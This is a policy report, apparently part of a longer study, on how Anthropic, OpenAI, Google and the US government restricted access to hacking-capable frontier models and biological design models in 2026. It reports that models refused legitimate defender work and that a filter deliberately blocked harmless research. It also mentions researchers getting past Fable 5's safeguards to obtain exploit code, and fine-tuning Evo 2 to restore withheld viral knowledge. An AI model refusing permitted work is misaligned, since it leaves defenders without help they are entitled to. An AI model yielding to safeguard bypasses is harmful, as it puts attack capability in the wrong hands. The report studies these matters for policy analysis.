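On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), anyone could use Fable 5, but classifiers (separate AI systems that look for dangerous requests) passed questions about hacking, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. This happened in fewer than 5 percent of sessions. Mythos 5 had no hacking filter, and Anthropic gave it only to selected cyber defenders and infrastructure providers.

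Fable 5's classifiers also screened for distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on a better model's answers. Anthropic said it had found large-scale attempts in authoritarian countries to copy Claude this way. This filter affects who leads more directly than the others do, because it makes it harder for rivals to catch up, and it also protects Anthropic's sales.

OpenAI restricts its models with a surrounding filter that blocks some requests and with training that makes the models refuse others. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes two levels of access for defenders. Daybreak Blue removes the filter around general models such as GPT-5.6 Sol. Daybreak Red offers GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version of Sol that has extra training in hacking tasks and refuses fewer requests.

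OpenAI tested the models on advanced requests, such as combining several software flaws into one attack. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5 percent of them for ordinary users and 2 percent for Blue users, while GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95 percent. Defenders who needed this kind of help therefore gained almost nothing from admission to the lower level, Blue.

All these barriers apply only to customers, so the developer can still use the full model for its own AI research.

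### Who received Mythos

Anthropic announced the first of these models, Claude Mythos Preview, on 7 April 2026. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic decided not to release the model to the public, and set up Project Glasswing so that defenders could use the model first.

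Anthropic named eleven outside launch partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, JPMorganChase, Microsoft, Nvidia and the Linux Foundation. It also admitted more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, and offered up to $100 million in free use. Anthropic said it did this because other developers would soon have models with the same skills and might not release them safely. Simon Willison, an independent software developer, found this persuasive and titled his launch-day post *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026).

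The White House objected to Anthropic's plan to give about 70 more companies access to Mythos, according to The Star's *White House against Anthropic expanding Mythos model access* (2026), which cites the Wall Street Journal. Officials were reportedly concerned about security and about whether Anthropic had enough computing power. Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026) reports that Anthropic denied computing power was a constraint.

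A month later Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, after several weeks of work with the government and others. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) gives the clearest account of how it chose partners. Each new partner had to meet security requirements, and a successful attack on its software could be catastrophic. For most partners, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency also received access, according to a Financial Times report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

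Organisations outside the project could benefit from its members' findings only if the members were free to share them. Anthropic changed its position in May and allowed partners to share information about threats with others who might have similar flaws, according to Reuters' *Anthropic to let partners share Mythos cybersecurity findings with others* (2026).

On 6 October Anthropic began accepting applications for access to Mythos through its Cyber Verification Program. The program had previously covered only less restricted versions of Anthropic's ordinary models. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out three levels.

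| Level | Main uses | Who can apply | Most users allowed | Review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analysing malicious software, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Identity check and description of the work; target of two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised test attacks and the tools for them | Organisations | 75 | Evidence of expertise and stronger security; target of two weeks |
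| Specialized Access | Authorised test attacks on critical systems, such as power grids | Organisations | 25 | In-depth review together with the US government; no target |

For the upper two levels, an organisation must state that it checks its staff's backgrounds, controls the devices they use and limits their outgoing network connections. Anthropic normally keeps records of use to look for abuse, and can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies. A rejected applicant can reapply after seven days.

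By mid-November the newest version was Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic offered to vetted cyber defenders and life scientists. It was much cheaper than Mythos Preview, which cost $25 per million input tokens (pieces of words) after the free credits ran out. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* gives a starting price of $8.

### Astra and Argon

OpenAI made a similar decision about GPT-6 Astra. On 1 September it said Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level for hacking under the company's safety rules. Axios' *Welcome to the AGI era* (2026) explains that such a model could find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance.

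OpenAI restricted Astra's hacking functions for longer than the rest of the model. From 3 September, a limited set of organisations in its Daybreak programme could use the general model, and OpenAI promised it to paying ChatGPT customers within days. It limited the strongest hacking functions to a small group of testers.

Fortune (2026) reports that these testers were responsible for protecting critical infrastructure and included the US government and companies already in OpenAI's trusted-access programme. OpenAI declined to name the organisations. It planned to extend access through Daybreak Blue once it was confident the model could help defenders without adding too much risk. By mid-November OpenAI also had a model called GPT-6 Cyber, which appears in Anthropic's published comparison of hacking scores.

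Daybreak accepts individuals as well as organisations. In August, OpenAI listed identity checks, account security, monitoring, limits on use and legal declarations among its controls. From September, it also required individual users to have a physical security key. Companies can also apply to build the models into security products they sell. OpenAI reviews applications and contacts applicants whose work it considers a good fit.

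When Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, it also restricted access at first. A developer may limit a launch because it wants careful users, but also because it is short of computing power or wants to find faults while it has few customers. Anthropic introduced Fable 5 to subscribers in stages because it expected very high demand, although it considered the model safe for general use. Argon's launch is comparable to that of Mythos only to the extent that Google chose users with a particular danger in mind and checked them for it. At least one outside evaluator, Gray Swan, has since tested Argon's resistance to hidden instructions.

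### When the government decides

The US government made its strongest intervention on 12 June, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It barred foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from accessing either model. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality, so it cut off everyone.

The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. They got it to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic says in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several weaker models could find the same flaws, and that every model it tested could write the same code. If so, the order did little to keep a dangerous capability from anyone. But Anthropic had a strong interest in this conclusion, and it said that the government's letter gave no specific details of the danger, so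 most of the public technical evidence came from Anthropic.

The order also affected those it was meant to protect. According to Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (2026), they included the National Security Agency, which was using the latest Mythos model. About 100 organisations regained access to Mythos 5 after two weeks. Anthropic describes those restored by 30 June as US organisations, and it was still negotiating access for other domestic and foreign partners. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July with a new classifier that blocked Amazon's method more than 99 percent of the time but also blocked more harmless requests.

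OpenAI came under similar pressure. Wingrove and Metz (2026) report in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* that the company gave the first preview of GPT-5.6 only to partners the government had approved. At the start of the year, the developers themselves decided who got access to their strongest models, but by the end of June they needed official approval for at least some of those decisions.

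American agencies disagreed about the risks. The Defense Department had declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk in March after a dispute over military use, while the National Security Agency kept using the company's model, Mythos. The government was using Mythos and criticizing its developer while also judging who else could have it.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that officials had worked with Anthropic to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with US interests (Fortune, 2026). Alignment with US interests is a different standard from safety, and a rule based on nationality, like the chip controls discussed earlier, does not depend on how careful a developer is.

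Anthropic accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe releases. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) asks for a process set by law that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts. After the controls ended, the company promised to give designated officials earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards. Officials could then test for problems before a release, but this would also give one government a head start over other defenders.

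### Limits on biological design models

Biological design models predict or generate the sequences and structures of DNA and proteins. They can help researchers develop medicines, but some could also help someone design a more dangerous virus or toxin. Their developers have limited the training data, access to the weights or the number of users.

In February 2025 the Arc Institute, a non-profit research organisation in California, released Evo 2, an open-weight model of DNA. The institute had trained it without the genomes of viruses that infect humans, other animals or plants, and the model performed poorly on such viruses.

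Anyone with the weights can try to restore the missing knowledge. Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025), in *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, trained Evo 2 further on sequences from 110 viruses that infect humans. The model became better at predicting the sequences of human viruses it had not seen. It could also identify mutations that help the virus behind Covid-19 escape the immune system, but scored only 0.6, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The further training partly undid the limit on data, though the restored skill was still weak.

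In 2024, the company EvolutionaryScale limited both the training data and access to the weights of its protein model ESM3. It trained a small version without data on viruses and toxins and published its weights, but offered larger versions through its own servers. Withholding weights is the stronger limit unless someone steals them, because outsiders can't retrain a model without its weights. However, independent researchers can't examine the larger versions as freely.

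Google DeepMind restricted access to AlphaFold 3, which predicts how proteins and other molecules fit together. In May 2024 it offered the model through a website for non-commercial research, with a daily limit on use. Six months later it released the code and let academic researchers apply for the weights. By then other groups had built similar models, including Boltz-1, which a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology made free even for commercial use. DeepMind's restrictions partly protected the drug-discovery business of its sister company, Isomorphic Labs, so they are weak evidence about limits designed purely for safety. But the rival models show that competitors can end a developer's exclusive control of a narrow model within months.

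General models may also make limits on specialised ones less useful. Anthropic tested Mythos 5 on predicting how genetic changes affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell, a step in designing gene therapies. Mythos-class models did better than specialised protein models, even though Anthropic hadn't trained them for the task. Because the same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus, Fable 5 passed most biology and chemistry questions to the weaker model.

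The filter blocked a lot of harmless research. Anthropic admitted that it was too broad and planned to let a small number of life scientists use a version without it. By November, researchers could apply through a separate Life Sciences Verification Program. Limits on specialised models can still help, but someone looking for dangerous biological advice may now try a general model first.

### How long the head start lasts

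The answer depends on what counts as the end of exclusivity.

| Capability | Start of restricted access | What ended or weakened it | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra as a general model | 3 September 2026 | Promised access for paying customers | Days |
| Mythos-class models for general work | 7 April 2026 | Public release of Fable 5 with filters | 9 weeks |
| Mythos-class hacking skills | 7 April 2026 | Applications open to individual defenders | 6 months |
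| AlphaFold 3's predictions | May 2024 | Similar open models | About 6 months or less |

Only the last row describes competitors catching up. In the others, the developer itself widened access, and it could have waited longer.

The UK AI Security Institute estimated in July 2026 that two leading Chinese open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind the frontier in hacking. If that lag applied to Mythos Preview, a model with similar skills would become available to download between early August and early November 2026. Anthropic forecast in June that many other AI companies would have Mythos-class models within 6 to 12 months. The two estimates measure different things, but both suggest that defenders have months rather than years to prepare. A model that catches up on test tasks may still be worse at the hardest attacks.

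In the earlier three-year race, six months of exclusive use by A would lower the overall risk by only about 0.3 percentage points. A six-month head start could still do a lot to prevent direct harm if defenders used it to repair important software.

By 2 June the first 50 or so partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, an average of about 200 each. Anthropic had also used the model to find a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and another in a line of video software that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the problem. The maintainers had repaired both before Anthropic announced the model.

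OpenAI reported similar results from GPT-5.6-Cyber in August. The model found two previously unknown flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from websites, and Google fixed the problem OpenAI reported. It also found more than 400 flaws in the core of a popular operating system. These could give an attacker greater control of a machine, and OpenAI was still working with others to repair them.

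These figures come from the developers and count discoveries rather than repairs. Anthropic says the bottleneck is now checking, reporting and repairing flaws. A repair protects only the people who install it, and a hospital or power company that updates its systems once a year could easily fail to install it before open-weight models can find the flaw. A more useful measure would be the share of serious flaws that users had removed from their systems by then.

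In response to the backlog, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announces $35 million in credits for work such as repairing open-source software, whose maintainers are often volunteers. Anthropic also let business customers scan their code with Mythos 5 through a security product, so they can get a list of flaws and suggested repairs without having unrestricted use of the model.

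Developers also have to extend restrictions to their ordinary models as those models become more capable. In Anthropic's November results, Mythos 5.1 scored 61.7 percent on a test of hacking scenarios, while Opus 5.5, which the public can use with safeguards on, scored 67.6 percent with them off. A few months after Mythos Preview, the company could no longer contain these skills by restricting one special model, and relied on filters and user checks across its models.

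### What the criteria selected for

The access rules required applicants to verify their identity, protect their accounts and have a legitimate use for the model. These are sensible conditions for a hacking tool, but meeting them is little evidence of how careful a developer will be with its own next model.

It is hard to tell whether commercial ties influenced who got access. Amazon, Google and Microsoft were launch partners, and all three sell access to Claude through their cloud services. But they also run much of the world's computing, so someone with no commercial interest would probably have chosen them too. A better test would be whether, among equally important organisations, those with business ties to Anthropic got access sooner.

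The evidence required for Red Team Access also favours established organisations. An internal team can support its application with a recognised security certificate or a bug bounty programme that has run for at least a year. A smaller testing firm without a recognised accreditation must have been registered for a year and employ at least two certified testers. These rules help keep out criminals using a new company name, but also delay skilled newcomers. Independent researchers can get only Defense Access.

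Restricting access can also be good for business. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview, and notes that selective access lets a company limit misuse while still charging for its strongest models. According to Fortune, OpenAI saw sales to cyber defenders as a critical source of revenue. The safety reasons may still have been real, since Anthropic could have sold Mythos Preview to far more customers in April and gave up that income for at least nine weeks.

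Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many cyber defenders found that models refused legitimate work. OpenAI responded with GPT-5.6-Cyber, a less restricted model. Anthropic said it had deliberately made Fable 5 block some harmless requests so that fewer harmful ones would get through. Ordinary customers were annoyed at having to wait for Astra, and Sam Altman apologised to them, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity*. Waiting a few days for a general model does much less harm than being refused help during a cyberattack.

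Danny Jenkins, who runs the security company ThreatLocker, argued in June that the government's controls restricted only organisations that desperately needed to test their systems. Nextgov noted that Chinese open models were beginning to show similar skills, and Jenkins's argument becomes stronger as they catch up. It was weaker in April, when few people outside the chosen group had anything comparable and even a few months' delay could give defenders time to fix their systems.

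Foreign organisations also had reason to worry that a US government decision could end their access overnight, even if they met all of Anthropic's security conditions. A hospital or power company abroad that had built its defences around Mythos would have had no warning on 12 June. Foreign governments may reasonably conclude that they need their own models, which would add developers to the race.

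Outsiders could check the safeguards better than they could check who was given access. The UK AI Security Institute looked for ways around Fable 5's filters and, in a brief test, made progress towards a general one. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation also tested the filters and, according to Anthropic, found them extraordinarily strong. Neither test shows whether the right organisations had access to Mythos. Anthropic named its launch partners, which allowed some scrutiny. OpenAI did not name its testers, so outsiders could not compare them with the reasons it gave for choosing them.

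In April Anthropic suggested that an independent body of companies and public organisations might eventually run such work. In October Anthropic was still deciding on applications itself, and the US government was involved in reviews for the top level. An independent body could publish its criteria, hear appeals from rejected applicants and report how many it admitted from each country and industry, without revealing which power company was testing which system.
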